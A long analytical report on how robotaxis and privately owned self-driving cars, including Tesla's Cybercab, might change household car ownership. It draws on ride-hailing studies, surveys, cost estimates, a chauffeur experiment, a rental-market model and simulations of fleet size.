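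Households that only postpone buying a car are easy to miscount. A household that sells an old car and buys another two years later lowers the number of cars only for those two years, but a survey during that time would record it as having given up a car.

### What happened when Uber and Lyft left, and when they arrived

The best evidence on actual behaviour comes from ride-hailing with human drivers, which has given people a car on demand for over a decade. Two well-known American studies seem to conflict on how it affected car ownership.

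In May 2016 voters in Austin, Texas, rejected a proposal to let Uber and Lyft keep using their own background checks for drivers, and both companies suspended service in the city. Robert Hampshire of the University of Michigan and his colleagues then surveyed former users online. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Measuring the Impact of Disruption of Uber/Lyft in Austin, Texas* reports that 45% of the 1,840 people surveyed had switched to a personal vehicle and 3% to public transport. The 45% includes the 8.9% of respondents who said they had bought a vehicle because of the suspension.

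The University of Michigan press release *Evidence that Uber, Lyft reduce car ownership* (2017) gives slightly different figures. In its sample of more than 1,200 people, 41% turned to their own vehicle and 42% to smaller ride-hailing companies. It also reports that people made the kind of trip they had last taken with Uber or Lyft 5.65 times a month before the suspension and 2.01 times after it.

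Fabusuyi, Hampshire and colleagues (2018) found in *Does the Disruption of Uber/Lyft Ride-Sharing Services Impact Users’ Vehicle Acquisitions?* that the odds of buying a vehicle were more than five times as high for people who had been extremely satisfied with Uber and Lyft as for other users. The odds for households with incomes above $100,000 were about half those for poorer households. The researchers suspected that richer households already had a car they could use.

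The Austin survey suggests that ride-hailing had been keeping some people from buying cars. But it had no comparison group in a city that kept ride-hailing, and some of the buyers might have bought a car that year anyway. Hampshire said that the results do not generalise to all of Austin or to other cities.

*The impact of Uber and Lyft on vehicle ownership, fuel economy* (Ward, Michalek and colleagues, 2020) uses vehicle registrations from 2011 to 2017, when the companies entered 224 American urban areas at different times. The study compared the trend in each area before and after entry with the trend in similar areas that had no service, adjusting for differences in income, population and other factors. Registrations per person rose by 0.7% on average after the companies arrived, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 1.3%.

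Individual urban areas differed widely from that average. Registrations fell significantly in 38 areas and rose significantly in 58, while the other 128 showed no clear change. The increases were larger where people already owned many cars and where the population was growing slowly. When Ward and colleagues grouped the same data by state instead of by urban area, the average effect was negative, as in their earlier study. Since its sign changes with the grouping, the average effect is probably small.

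The two studies measured different groups of people. Hampshire's team asked riders what they did, while registrations also include the cars of Uber and Lyft drivers, some of whom bought a vehicle to work. As an invented example, suppose a city has 1 million cars and 50,000 regular riders, and 9% of those riders own one car fewer because of ride-hailing, which removes 4,500 cars. If 11,500 drivers each buy a car, registrations rise by a net 7,000, or 0.7%. Both results could therefore be true of the same city, although Ward and colleagues could not separate drivers' purchases from riders' decisions.

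The Austin rate still looks too high for typical riders. In a 2026 survey by the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center, about 28% of Los Angeles County residents had used ride-hailing with a driver in the past year. If 8.9% of them would own an extra car without it, ride-hailing would have removed about 25 cars for every 1,000 adults, or over 2% of cars at roughly one car per adult. Fewer people used ride-hailing in the years that Ward and colleagues studied, but ride-hailing drivers would have had to buy a great many cars to offset a fall even half as large.

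For robotaxis, only the effect on riders is relevant, because people will not need to buy cars to work as drivers, and forecasters count the company's own vehicles separately. The 0.7% increase is therefore no reason to expect households to buy more cars when robotaxis arrive, although it shows that several years of ride-hailing did not produce a large national fall in ownership. Schaller (2019) noted that car ownership was growing faster than population even in America's most walkable and transit-oriented cities, after growing slowly, if at all, from the mid-2000s to 2012. Incomes, fuel prices and much else changed over the same years, so the trend alone cannot show how ride-hailing affected ownership.

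### What people say they would do

Few people can use robotaxis every day, so researchers ask people to imagine doing so. Wadud and Chintakayala gave 800 adults in London and Manchester three sets of choices between owning a self-driving car, hiring one for themselves, and sharing a hired one with strangers.

| Option | Price per mile | Wait on most trips | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own a self-driving car | 90p to 110p | None | 49.7% |
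| Hire one alone | 70p to 90p | 4 to 12 minutes | 33.1% |
| Share a hired one | 50p to 70p | 5 to 20 minutes | 17.2% |

Waits for either hired option could be 5 to 15 minutes longer at busy times. People chose to own about half the time, although riding alone in a hired car was 20p a mile cheaper on average. After allowing for price and waiting, Wadud and Chintakayala estimated that ownership was worth 31p a mile to women who had a car and free parking at home. That is about £2,020 a year at average English mileage, less than half of the $6,500 in the American survey. It is also an upper estimate, because men on average had no clear preference between owning and hiring, and neither did people without a car or car owners without free parking.

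The table does not show that half of households would give up their cars, because the survey did not offer the option of keeping an ordinary car. The researchers left it out to separate feelings about ownership from distrust of the technology. They cite an earlier study in which a quarter of respondents would not have used shared self-driving cars even for free. One in five people in their own sample also had no car to give up.

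In *Shared autonomous vehicles and their potential impacts on household vehicle ownership* (2019), Menon, Barbour and colleagues asked people in one-car households how likely they were to consider giving up their only car if shared self-driving cars were available. They asked people in households with more cars how likely they were to consider giving up one. The answers varied with gender, generation, commuting habits and experience of crashes. The respondents were university staff and AAA members, who may travel differently from other Americans, and many people who would consider giving up a car might not do it.

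Many surveys describe a service that works well everywhere, and respondents don't have to rely on it after they answer. Willingness to give up a car also depends on whether rides are shared. In the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey, Batur and Pendyala found that 24.7% of adults would be comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, but only 16.1% would be comfortable sharing one with strangers. Estimates from surveys that assume cheap shared rides will be too high, because many people would refuse to share.

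Even the opinions of experienced users are hard to interpret. *Can Ride Hailing Services Reduce Car Ownership*, a study of three large Latin American metropolitan areas, found that people who used ride-hailing more often were more likely to believe it could reduce their need for a car. The service may have changed their minds, or people who needed a car less may have used it more. Forecasters who have only stated intentions to work from should assume that substantially fewer households will give up a car than say they would, and should show results for several sizes of reduction. No study has yet tracked whether people who say they would give up a car because of robotaxis later do so.

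### What robotaxi riders have done so far

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured whether robotaxi riders own fewer cars than they did before, or fewer than similar people who don't ride. The 2026 edition of JD Power's *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study* surveys people in six cities and covers how robotaxis affect decisions about car ownership, but the company sells the results by subscription and its public description gives no figures.

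The closest public data cover rides rather than car ownership. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used emailed receipts to follow 268 Uber customers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix who started using Waymo in the second half of 2025. Their combined rides with Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose from 22.8 per person in the first half of 2025 to 25.3 in the first half of 2026. Among 9,493 Uber customers in the same places who never used Waymo, rides per person fell from 12.9 to 11.4.

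The extra rides could have replaced trips in the riders' own cars, trips by bus, or evenings at home. Receipts don't show which, or whether anyone sold a car. At 4.25 miles each, the average for a Waymo trip in California, 25.3 rides come to only about 108 miles in six months, while the average American car covers 5,000 in that time. These riders were also unusually heavy users of ride-hailing before they tried Waymo.

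In China, Wang and colleagues surveyed 462 people who had ridden in robotaxis, and 39% were willing to switch from other forms of transport, for an average of 3.6 extra rides a week. The share ranged from 54% in Beijing to 21% in Wuhan. The study groups private cars with buses and subways, so some of these people would be switching from public transit. Like the YipitData panel, it counts trips, not the cars each household owns.

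In Los Angeles, for example, an effect on car ownership would be hard to detect now. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 5% of 1,280 county residents, or about 64 people, had used a driverless ride service. According to LAist, Waymo did not yet serve any major airport, the San Fernando Valley or the San Gabriel Valley. A household that often goes to any of those places could not rely on Waymo instead of a car. A convincing study would follow household car registrations inside and outside a service area for several years and exclude the company's own vehicles.

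### From give-up rates to fewer cars

This example uses an invented region with 1 million households, of which 100,000 have no car, 400,000 have one and 500,000 have two. It assumes that robotaxis become cheap and reliable enough for 4% of one-car households to give up their only car and 15% of two-car households to give up one of theirs.

| | One-car households | Two-car households | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
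| Households | 400,000 | 500,000 | 900,000 |
| Cars before | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Share giving up one car | 4% | 15% | 10.1% |
| Cars given up | 16,000 | 75,000 | 91,000 |
| Cars left | 384,000 | 925,000 | 1,309,000 |
| Fall in cars | 4% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

About 10% of car-owning households give up a car, but the number of cars falls by only 6.5%, because most of those households keep another. A forecaster who applied the 15% to all 1.4 million cars would predict a loss of 210,000, more than twice the correct figure. This mistake can be hard to spot in published forecasts of total ownership that don't say whether a percentage refers to households or to cars.

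The total depends mostly on two-car households, and therefore on whether robotaxis serve the areas where they live. If the service reached only half of those households because the rest lived in outer suburbs, the region would lose 53,500 cars, or 3.8%. If the 4% and 15% came from a survey, and only a third of the people who said they would give up a car did so, the region would lose about 30,000 cars, or 2.2%, even with full coverage.

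The fall would also take years. If households decide only when a car needs replacing, and a tenth of cars reach that point each year, only 9,100 of the 91,000 cars would go in the first year. That is 0.65% of the region's cars, and a change in fuel prices or the local economy could hide a drop that small.

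## Allowing for self-driving cars that people own themselves

Households that find robotaxis too slow or too scarce may still want a car that drives itself. In November 2026, Tesla began inviting selected customers to buy the Cybercab for personal use. A household that buys one might sell its other car, or it might keep both and travel much further. A forecast that counts only robotaxis can therefore misestimate both the number of cars and the vehicle miles.

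### Tesla's offer to private buyers

The Cybercab costs $29,990 before tax, plus a compulsory subscription of $299 a month. The subscription pays for the driving system, data connection, roadside assistance and routine maintenance, including tyres (Muller, *Tesla's Cybercab*, 2026). The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so it cannot move without the subscription. An owner who cancels the $99 monthly driver-assistance plan on any other Tesla can still drive the car (TechSpot, *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers*, 2026).

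The first sales agreements also limit what owners can do with the car:

- **Resale.** Owners need Tesla's permission to sell or transfer the car. The penalty for ignoring this is at least $50,000, and Tesla can disable the car remotely.
- **Lending.** Owners generally have to ride along, although Tesla can allow exceptions through its app.
- **Hiring out.** Owners may not use the car for ride-hailing or deliveries without Tesla's authorisation, and for now they cannot add it to Tesla's own fleet.
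- **Area.** The car works only where Tesla runs its robotaxi service, and Tesla can change the boundaries. Potter, in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, lists parts of eight cities, five in Texas and three in Florida.
- **Fees.** Tesla can raise the subscription price with 30 days' notice.

A car that seats two and cannot leave its service area is no use for a family holiday, so few households could make it their only car. It competes mainly with ordinary second cars and with robotaxis in the same city. Muller adds that nobody yet knows whether an owner will be able to send it alone to collect a spouse or a teenager. Its value to a household with several drivers depends heavily on this.

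Federal regulators could still interrupt the sales. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is examining Tesla's certification that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, which are typically written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals. Tesla opened orders only two months after the agency demanded answers (Anderson, 2026, *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To Private Buyers, With Prices Starting At $29,990*). It is also unclear how governments will regulate self-driving cars that individuals own, or how Tesla and the owner would share liability after a crash.

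Tesla plans to start delivering the Cybercab in Austin in December 2026. Buyers pay a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit, but Tesla does not guarantee the date and has not said how many cars it will sell rather than keep for its own fleet. Other carmakers have been more cautious with private buyers, as Mercedes-Benz's return to Level 2+ suggests. Forecasters can use the Cybercab's price in their estimates, but they do not yet have evidence of how owners will use such a car.

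### What a mile in a Cybercab would cost

This estimate assumes that a Cybercab is driven 15,000 miles a year and loses 60% of its price in five years, that insurance costs as much as AAA's 2026 average for a new car, and that electricity costs 5 cents a mile. Tesla includes the first month's subscription in the price.

| | Per year | Per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $3,599 | 24.0¢ |
| Subscription | $3,528 | 23.5¢ |
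| Insurance | $2,098 | 14.0¢ |
| Electricity | $750 | 5.0¢ |
| **Total before finance and tax** | **$9,975** | **66.5¢** |

With AAA's 2025 figure for insurance, the Cybercab's total would be about 64 cents a mile. That is slightly less than AAA's average new car, which costs 72.5 cents in 2026 without finance charges, registration and taxes. But the Cybercab is a small car, and AAA's small sedan costs only about 62 cents a mile with those items included. A Cybercab owner would pay extra for not having to drive, and the car couldn't leave the city.

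The weakest assumption is depreciation, because nobody has resold a Cybercab and owners need permission to do so. If the car were worth nothing after five years, the cost would rise to about 82 cents a mile. The subscription price could also change. TechSpot reports that Elon Musk called $299 "too high" and suggested $115, which would lower the cost to 52 cents a mile. The allowance for electricity is probably generous. Teslarati reports a 48-kilowatt-hour battery and a range of 290 to 300 miles, so 5 cents a mile would cover electricity at about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

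Over 90% of the yearly cost of owning a self-driving car is fixed. At 10,000 miles a year, the car costs 97 cents a mile. Owning one is cheaper than taking robotaxis at $1 a mile only above about 9,700 miles a year, or above about 4,700 if the fare is $2 a mile.

However, once a household owns the car, another mile costs 5 cents, compared with 29 cents in AAA's average car. An owner could avoid a parking charge by sending the car ten miles home, which would use 50 cents of electricity.

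### One car for a whole household

Two people who work in different places often need two ordinary cars, even if they travel at different times. A self-driving car could take one person to work, drive home empty and pick up the other.

Schoettle and Sivak (2015), in *Potential Impact of Self-Driving Vehicles on Household Vehicle Demand and Usage*, estimated how many cars American households could do without if they shared a self-driving car in this way. According to University of Michigan's *Driverless vehicles*, they used the National Household Travel Survey, which records when each person's trips start and stop. They then counted how many drivers in each household were on the road at the same time. GlobalSpec's *Could Driverless Vehicles Mean Fewer Cars, More Miles?* (2015) reports that on an average day, nearly 84% of households had no overlapping trips, just under 15% had two drivers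 whose trips overlapped, and under 2% had three.

If those households need one, two and three cars respectively, the average is about 1.2 cars per household. DBusiness' *Driverless Cars Could Mean Fewer Vehicles on the Road* reports that this would be 43% below the actual average of 2.1. Each remaining car would cover 20,406 miles a year instead of 11,661, a 75% increase.

The 75% is the increase in miles per car. Multiplying cars by miles per car gives about 24,500 miles per household both before and after, so the calculation only spreads the same miles over fewer cars. It leaves out the miles that cars would have to drive empty so that people could share them. Heavier use would also wear cars out sooner. The Detroit Bureau reports that a car's life would shorten from 11.4 years to 6.5, in which case households would buy about as many cars each year as they do now.

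Schoettle and Sivak described their result as an upper bound, partly because they did not know whether the gaps between trips were long enough for the car to return home. For example, one member of a hypothetical couple leaves for work at 7:45 and arrives at 8:15, and the other leaves at 8:20. Their trips don't overlap, so under the method they would need only one car. But the car would not get home until 8:45, so the second person would leave 25 minutes late.

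If the couple could shift their hours, sharing one self-driving car would save them money. They now drive a total of 36 miles a day in two cars. A shared car would drive 60, including 24 with nobody in it. Over 230 working days, those empty miles would cost about $1,600 at AAA's average running cost, or under $300 at the Cybercab's. Both are much less than the fixed costs of an average new car, which AAA puts at $8,506 a year. For many couples, then, scheduling would be a bigger obstacle than cost.

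Counting clashes on a single day also understates how many households need a second car, because people buy enough cars for their busy days. If every household had the same 16% chance of a clash each day, about 58% would have at least one in a five-day week. If the same households had clashes every day, the figure would stay at 16%. The true share must be between the two, but the survey can't narrow the range because it covers only one day of travel per household.

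Zhang, Guhathakurta and Khalil (2018) found a much smaller fall in ownership among Atlanta households than Schoettle and Sivak's 43%. One would expect a smaller fall once the car needs time to drive from one person to the next and everyone still has to arrive when they do now. Forecasters should therefore treat 1.2 cars per household as a lower limit and base their central estimate on the timetables of individual households.

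Robotaxis could make it easier for a household to share a car. A couple whose trips clash once a week could share one car and take a robotaxi for the trip it can't cover. At $20 a ride, 52 rides would cost $1,040 a year, far less than a second car. Private self-driving cars and robotaxis could together reduce ownership in a way that neither would alone, and a forecast that models them separately would miss this effect.

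### What households did when they had a chauffeur

Timetables show which cars a household could do without if its travel stayed the same. In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles*, Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) gave households a chauffeur to find out how travel itself might change. The chauffeur did all the driving in the household's own car and ran errands alone when asked, much as a self-driving car might.

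The team first tried the method in 2017, giving each of 13 people from different households in the San Francisco Bay Area a chauffeur for a week. Their vehicle miles were 83% higher that week than in the weeks before and after, and empty trips accounted for about a fifth of the increase. With only 13 people, a few unusual weeks could change the average a lot; one retiree went from 117 miles a week to 516.

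For the larger study, the researchers invited 862 households in the Sacramento region that had taken part in a 2018 travel survey. They recruited 50, and 43 finished before the pandemic stopped the work in early 2020. Each household had a chauffeur for 60 hours a week; 34 households had one for one week and nine for two. Tracking devices in every household car and an app on people's phones recorded trips during the chauffeur period and for a week before and after it. Households did not pay the chauffeur, but they paid for fuel, tolls and parking.

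Vehicle miles rose by 60%. Empty trips made up 47.5% of the increase, and trips by friends, relatives and children without an adult from the household made up another 6.1%. Most of the empty miles came from driving to pick someone up or returning home after dropping someone off, sometimes to avoid parking in central Sacramento. Only 13% came from errands.

The averages hide large differences between households:

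| Households | Change in vehicle miles | Change without empty trips |
|---|---|---|
| All 43 | +60% | +33% |
| Older people | +121% | +101% |
| Families with children | +18% | −10% |
| Under 127 miles a week in the 2018 survey | +137% | +110% |
| Over 243 miles a week in the 2018 survey | +27% | +5% |

Older people gained the most freedom. Five had said that a health condition or anxiety limited their driving at night or on highways, and as a group they made 74% more night trips with the chauffeur. The largest increase, 700%, was in a household where one member could not drive because of a disability and had relied on public transport. The extra miles benefit these households, though they also add traffic.

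The experiment also tested whether one car could replace two. Miles in the chauffeured car rose by 114%, while miles in the households' other cars fell by 53%. Some households stopped using their other cars, and one participant imagined owning a single driverless car instead of two. But miles in the other cars fell by only 19% in families with children, compared with 62% for older people and for families without children. Families with children often have the most cars and the busiest schedules, so applying the 53% average to them would overstate how many cars they could sell.

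Public transport trips fell by 71% and ride-hailing trips by 58%. The fall in ride-hailing suggests that private self-driving cars would take customers from robotaxis, since an owner has a car that comes to the door. But Sacramento households made only about 2% of their trips by public transport, so the 71% figure is based on a small number of trips.

Several features of the experiment could have inflated the increase. Participants didn't pay for the driver, and a third said they had moved some activities into the chauffeur week. Of the nine households that had a chauffeur for two weeks, six drove less in the second. Leaving out trips that started or ended outside the region lowers the overall rise to 44%. Also, 67% of participants said they couldn't wait for self-driving cars, and 88% of the sample had a degree, compared with 29% of people in the region.

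Other features of the study may instead have led it to underestimate how much people would use self-driving cars. In the exit survey, 70% of participants said they would have used a real self-driving car more. Some felt awkward with a stranger in the car, or cancelled late trips to spare the driver. A limit of 60 hours also discouraged spontaneous trips, and the study excluded households without a car, some of which might have travelled much more.

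Even if these biases cancelled out, 60% would be a poor guide to national traffic. Other drivers in Sacramento carried on as usual, so participants never faced the congestion that thousands of extra cars would cause. That congestion would discourage some of the extra trips, though perhaps not the empty ones, because nobody would be in the car during the delay. A week or two was also too short to show whether anyone would sell a car or eventually move further from work.

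These results can be applied to the invented region used for the give-up rates, which has 1.4 million cars, each driven 10,000 miles. Suppose that 50,000 of its two-car households replace one car with a self-driving model, that a third of them then sell the other car, and that all 50,000 drive 30% more, half the Sacramento increase. The region would have about 16,700 fewer cars, a 1.2% drop, but 300 million more vehicle miles, a 2.1% rise. Robotaxis could also reduce the number of cars while adding miles, so traffic alone cannot show whether robotaxis or privately owned self-driving cars are spreading.

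### Renting out an idle car

A household that uses its self-driving car for an hour a day could, in principle, hire it out for the rest of the day. When Musk introduced the Cybercab in 2024, he described owners earning money from it while they slept or worked. Tesla's current terms forbid this, but TechSpot reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has suggested the company might let customers' cars join its fleet in the second quarter of 2027.

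Rental income would make a car cheaper to own, which should encourage people to buy, but it would also put more cars on hire, which should encourage other people to sell. *To Own or Not to Own? Endogenous Ownership in Peer-to-Peer Sharing* (Li and Zardini, 2026) uses a model to find out which effect is larger. Earlier models of this market mostly took the number of owners as given.

People in the model differ only in *x*, the share of the day for which they need a car. Each person compares two payoffs:

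- An owner gets *x* − *c* + *su*(*a* − *bx*).
- A non-owner gets *xR*.

Here *c* is the cost of owning the car, *s* is the share of the day for which the owner offers it for hire, and *u* is the share of that time for which it carries a paying passenger. The owner's net income from each unit of paid use is *a*. The term *bx* is the cost of finding the car busy when the owner wants it back, which is higher for people who need it more. *R* is the value of travelling without owning a car, which rises when hired cars are easy to find and arrive quickly.

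These payoffs divide people into groups. An owner offers the car for all its idle hours if *a* is larger than *bx*, and otherwise never offers it. Heavy users buy a car because they need one so often, and many keep it to themselves. People with moderate needs may find hired cars good enough. If rental income is high enough, people who hardly travel also buy cars, because they can hire them out nearly all day. Li and Zardini call these people investment owners.

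Each person's decision depends on what others decide. When more people offer cars, waits get shorter and fewer people need their own, but each car also sits idle longer and earns less. Li and Zardini therefore looked for combinations of decisions in which nobody would gain by changing their own. They used American travel and cost data, including an average of 58.6 minutes of car travel per person a day.

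In one case, all travel and hiring take place within the same 12 hours, and there are 20 potential users per square kilometre. An ordinary car costs $31.72 a day, and self-driving equipment adds $10. The table shows the share of people in each group.

| | Without renting | With renting |
|---|---|---|
| Own a car for their own use | 34.40% | 10.44% |
| Buy a car to rent it out | 0% | 12.44% |
| Own no car | 65.60% | 77.12% |
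| **Total owning a car** | **34.40%** | **22.88%** |

In the model, renting leads 23.96% of people to give up a car and 12.44% to buy one as an investment, so ownership falls by 11.52 percentage points. Without renting, owning a car is worthwhile for people who need it for more than about 67 minutes a day. Renting raises that threshold to about 110 minutes, and people between the two thresholds give up their cars. The investors are people who need a car for less than about 19 minutes a day.

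Passengers pay $18.75 an hour, the platform that arranges the rides keeps a quarter, and running the car costs $6 an hour. That leaves the investor who owns the car about $8.06 for each paid hour. The car also costs $41.72 a day, so to break even it must carry paying passengers for at least 5.2 hours out of 12, and slightly more once the cost of driving to each pickup is included.

Ownership can rise instead when self-driving cars are expensive and many people live close together. Few people then own a car for their own use, so few can give one up. But many people want rides, and each hired car stays busy enough to attract investors. In the model, this happens mainly when travel is spread over all 24 hours. The result also depends on the fare. In a dense market where the equipment costs $30 a day, renting raises ownership once the fare passes about $20.50 an hour.

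No market forms when everyone travels in the same four hours. Even a car that carried paying passengers for the whole four hours would earn only $32.25, barely more than the $31.72 an ordinary car costs, and driving to pickups would use up some of that time. People who own a car for their own use would not rent it out either. In the model they need it for at least 51 minutes a day, but with only four hours available, anyone who needs a car for more than about 37 minutes loses more from finding it busy than they gain in rent. Real commuting is less concentrated than this, but parked cars are still a poorer source of rides than they look, because most of them are idle at the same time, when few people want a ride.

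The model probably overstates how hard it would be for an investor to break even. Its daily cost of $31.72 is AAA's full 2025 figure, which already includes fuel and maintenance for 15,000 miles a year, but the model adds another $6 for every hour of hire. If the daily cost included only fixed costs, it would be about $22 for an ordinary car, and an investor would break even after 2.7 paid hours. A four-hour market would then be difficult but not clearly impossible.

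In other respects the model is biased toward renting. It leaves out company fleets, which could undercut private owners, and sets the value of buses, bicycles and all other alternatives to zero. It also counts cars but not the miles they drive, so its results don't rule out more traffic even if ownership falls. Its percentages illustrate how the market might work but are not suitable for forecasting what would happen in a real city.

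In the cases Li and Zardini tested, the terms that earned a rental platform the most never reduced car ownership, and with equipment at $30 a day they raised it by about six points. Forecasters should therefore be wary of assuming that a platform would want fewer private cars. City rules can also backfire. Limiting the hours when owners could hire out a car sometimes raised ownership, by up to 14.3 points, because rides became scarce and people who had relied on them bought cars again.

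### Whether cheaper hardware would favour owners or fleets

A robotaxi spreads the cost of its sensors and computers over far more miles than a private car does, so expensive equipment favours fleets. For example, equipment that lasts five years would cover 50,000 miles in a private car driven 10,000 miles a year. In a robotaxi driven 50,000 miles a year, it would cover 250,000 miles, a third of them without a passenger.

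| Equipment cost | Private car, per mile | Robotaxi, per mile ridden | Robotaxi's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 80¢ | 24¢ | 56¢ |
| $5,000 | 10¢ | 3¢ | 7¢ |

Cheaper self-driving equipment lowers the cost of both robotaxis and privately owned self-driving cars, but it removes most of the robotaxi's advantage. The robotaxi company still has other costs, most of which a household avoids. In Li and Zardini's model, ownership also rises as the equipment gets cheaper. When no one rents out their car, about 15% of people own a self-driving car if the equipment costs $30 a day, 34% if it costs $10, and half if it costs nothing extra.

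The case for fleets starts with how little households use their cars. Even if the self-driving equipment were free, a household would still have to buy and insure the car, which loses most of its value while parked. If competition also pushed fares down to about $1 a mile, owning would no longer be cheaper for many households. In the same model, cheap cars also mean more owners who use theirs barely enough to justify the cost, and who would give them up if they could easily hire one.

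The Cybercab costs less than many ordinary new cars, but owning one may not be cheap. Potter's ten-year total of $65,600 includes about $35,600 in subscription fees, which is more than the price of the car. A fleet that owns its driving system doesn't have to pay another company for it. The maker can choose whether to sell a car or keep it, and can change the fee later if owners start earning good money from renting out their cars.

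TechSpot estimates that a private buyer would pay Tesla about $47,600 over five years. A robotaxi that carried passengers for 33,000 miles a year at $2 a mile would bring in $66,000 a year, although charging, cleaning, staff and insurance would take a large share. While fares are that high and cars are scarce, a maker with its own fleet has good reason to keep most of its cars. At $1 a mile, revenue would halve but many of the costs would not, so selling to households would be much more attractive.

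Private sales could therefore grow later than fleets, once fares have fallen and the cars can travel between cities. For the next few years, the terms of sale will be at least as useful as the price of the hardware for predicting private sales. A Cybercab with a $115 subscription could replace many second cars if it could pick up a child without an adult on board and drive to the next city. Under the terms Tesla offered in November 2026, the most likely buyers are people who live and work inside one service area, travel enough to justify the fixed cost, and have another car for other trips.

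## Working out how many robotaxis would replace the cars given up

At the busiest time of day, a robotaxi company needs enough vehicles to carry everyone who has given up a car and wants to travel. A fleet large enough for half past five in the afternoon has far more vehicles than it needs at three in the morning. The number of cars each robotaxi can replace therefore depends more on how many people want to travel at once than on how long the average car sits parked.

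### The busiest hour

The number of vehicles busy at any moment equals the number of trips per hour multiplied by the hours each trip takes. Those hours must include the drive to the pickup and the time riders take to get in, because the vehicle can't serve anyone else meanwhile. Some vehicles will also be at a depot for charging, cleaning or repairs. So:

fleet size = peak trips per hour × hours per trip ÷ share of vehicles available

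Suppose households in a hypothetical city give up 400,000 cars and make 100,000 robotaxi trips in the busiest hour. If each trip takes up a vehicle for half an hour, 50,000 vehicles are busy at once. If 85% of the fleet is available, the company needs about 59,000 vehicles, and each replaces 6.8 private cars. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

| Change | Fleet | Replacement ratio |
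|---|---|---|
| None | 59,000 | 6.8 |
| Twice as many trips in the busiest hour | 118,000 | 3.4 |
| Each trip takes 40 minutes, because of long pickups or slow traffic | 78,000 | 5.1 |
| Only 75% of vehicles are available | 67,000 | 6.0 |
| Half of riders share with one other party, and shared rides take 25% longer | 48,000 | 8.4 |
| Half of the trips are by people who didn't give up a car | 59,000 | 3.4 |

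In the last row, people have given up only 200,000 cars, but the company still needs the full fleet because bus riders and people who kept their cars want rides too. The formula leaves out trips outside the busiest hour because the company can serve them with vehicles it already has, though they do bring in fares and add mileage.

### From simulated trips to cars replaced

In published simulations, each robotaxi replaces anywhere from under 3 to nearly 12 cars. The highest figure, which is also one of the best known, comes from *The Travel and Environmental Implications of Shared Autonomous Vehicles* (Fagnant and Kockelman, 2014), which simulated a ten-mile-square city modelled loosely on Austin, Texas. The simulation generated about 60,600 trips a day, or about 3.5% of the area's trips, timed like those in the US National Household Travel Survey. No trip was longer than 15 miles.

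To find the fleet size, the program added a vehicle whenever someone had waited ten minutes. The average over 20 such runs was 1,688 vehicles, and the program then simulated that fleet for 100 days. Each vehicle served about 36 trips a day, carrying one party at a time, and the average wait was under 20 seconds.

The model contains no private cars, so Fagnant and Kockelman had to estimate how many the fleet would replace. In the national survey, each licensed driver made 3.02 trips a day by private vehicle, and there were 0.99 household vehicles per driver, which gives 3.05 trips a day per vehicle. A robotaxi that serves 35.9 trips a day therefore handles as many trips as 11.8 household vehicles.

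This conversion overstates how many cars each robotaxi could replace, because the 3.05 trips include long ones, which keep a car busy for longer, while the simulated robotaxis made only short ones. Fagnant and Kockelman also report that no more than about 10% of American household vehicles are in use at once. If robotaxis took over all household vehicle trips without shared rides, each could replace at most about ten vehicles, even if they needed no time for pickups or cleaning.

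The result also depends on how much travel happens at rush hour. With the travel pattern of Seattle, where more people travel at rush hour, the fleet grew to 2,134 vehicles and each served 28.3 trips a day. The same conversion then gives 9.3 cars replaced per robotaxi. Slower and longer rush hours, tested separately, raised the fleet to 1,872 because each trip occupied a vehicle for longer.

### Waiting times and spare vehicles

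A company can run a smaller fleet if its riders will wait longer. When Fagnant and Kockelman cut their fleet to 1,400 vehicles, each served 43.5 trips a day and would replace about 14 cars. But almost 12% of riders then waited at least five minutes, compared with under 0.5% with the original fleet.

*Toward a Systematic Approach to the Design and Evaluation of Automated Mobility-on-Demand*, a 2014 study of Singapore by Spieser, Treleaven and colleagues, shows how much the waiting standard can affect the number of robotaxis needed. It estimated how many could replace every form of personal transport there, including buses and trains. The study scaled up about 56,700 trips from a 2008 household survey, used the records of more than 10,000 taxis to estimate traffic speeds, and assumed that separate parties would not share rides.

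The researchers first calculated the smallest fleet that could keep up with demand at all:

minimum fleet = total distance to be driven in a day ÷ distance one vehicle can drive in a day

The total includes some unavoidable empty driving. If more people travel into the centre than out of it in the morning, some vehicles have to go back empty to fetch the next riders. The result was 92,693 vehicles, or one for every 8.4 of the 779,890 passenger vehicles in Singapore in 2011. But this calculation spreads the driving over 24 hours and ignores when people need to travel.

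Spieser and colleagues then simulated larger fleets. With 250,000 vehicles, peak waits reached about 30 minutes. With 300,000, they stayed below 15 minutes, and the ratio was 2.6. Keeping waits that short therefore cut the ratio by more than two thirds for the same city and trips. The ratio would be higher than 2.6 for a fleet that served only former car owners, because the simulated fleet also carried everyone who now takes a bus or train.

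Electric fleets need additional spare vehicles to cover for those that are charging. Chen, Kockelman and Hanna (2016) found in *Operations of a shared, autonomous, electric vehicle fleet* that each shared vehicle could replace 3.7 to 6.8 private cars, depending on the type of vehicle and charger.

### Shared rides and cars from outside the city

The claim that robotaxis could remove nine out of ten cars comes from the International Transport Forum's *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015). It simulated a weekday in Lisbon on the city's real street network, with robotaxis replacing every car and bus. People walked or cycled trips of less than a kilometre. Half of the scenarios also included the metro, which people took if it served their trip well. Robotaxis had to arrive within five minutes, and shared rides could take at most 20% longer than direct ones.

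| Scenario | Robotaxis needed | Replacement ratio | Change in vehicle kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers share rides, with metro | 21,120 | 9.6 | +6% |
| Strangers share rides, no metro | 25,917 | 7.8 | +22% |
| No shared rides, with metro | 34,082 | 6.0 | +44% |
| No shared rides, no metro | 46,249 | 4.4 | +89% |

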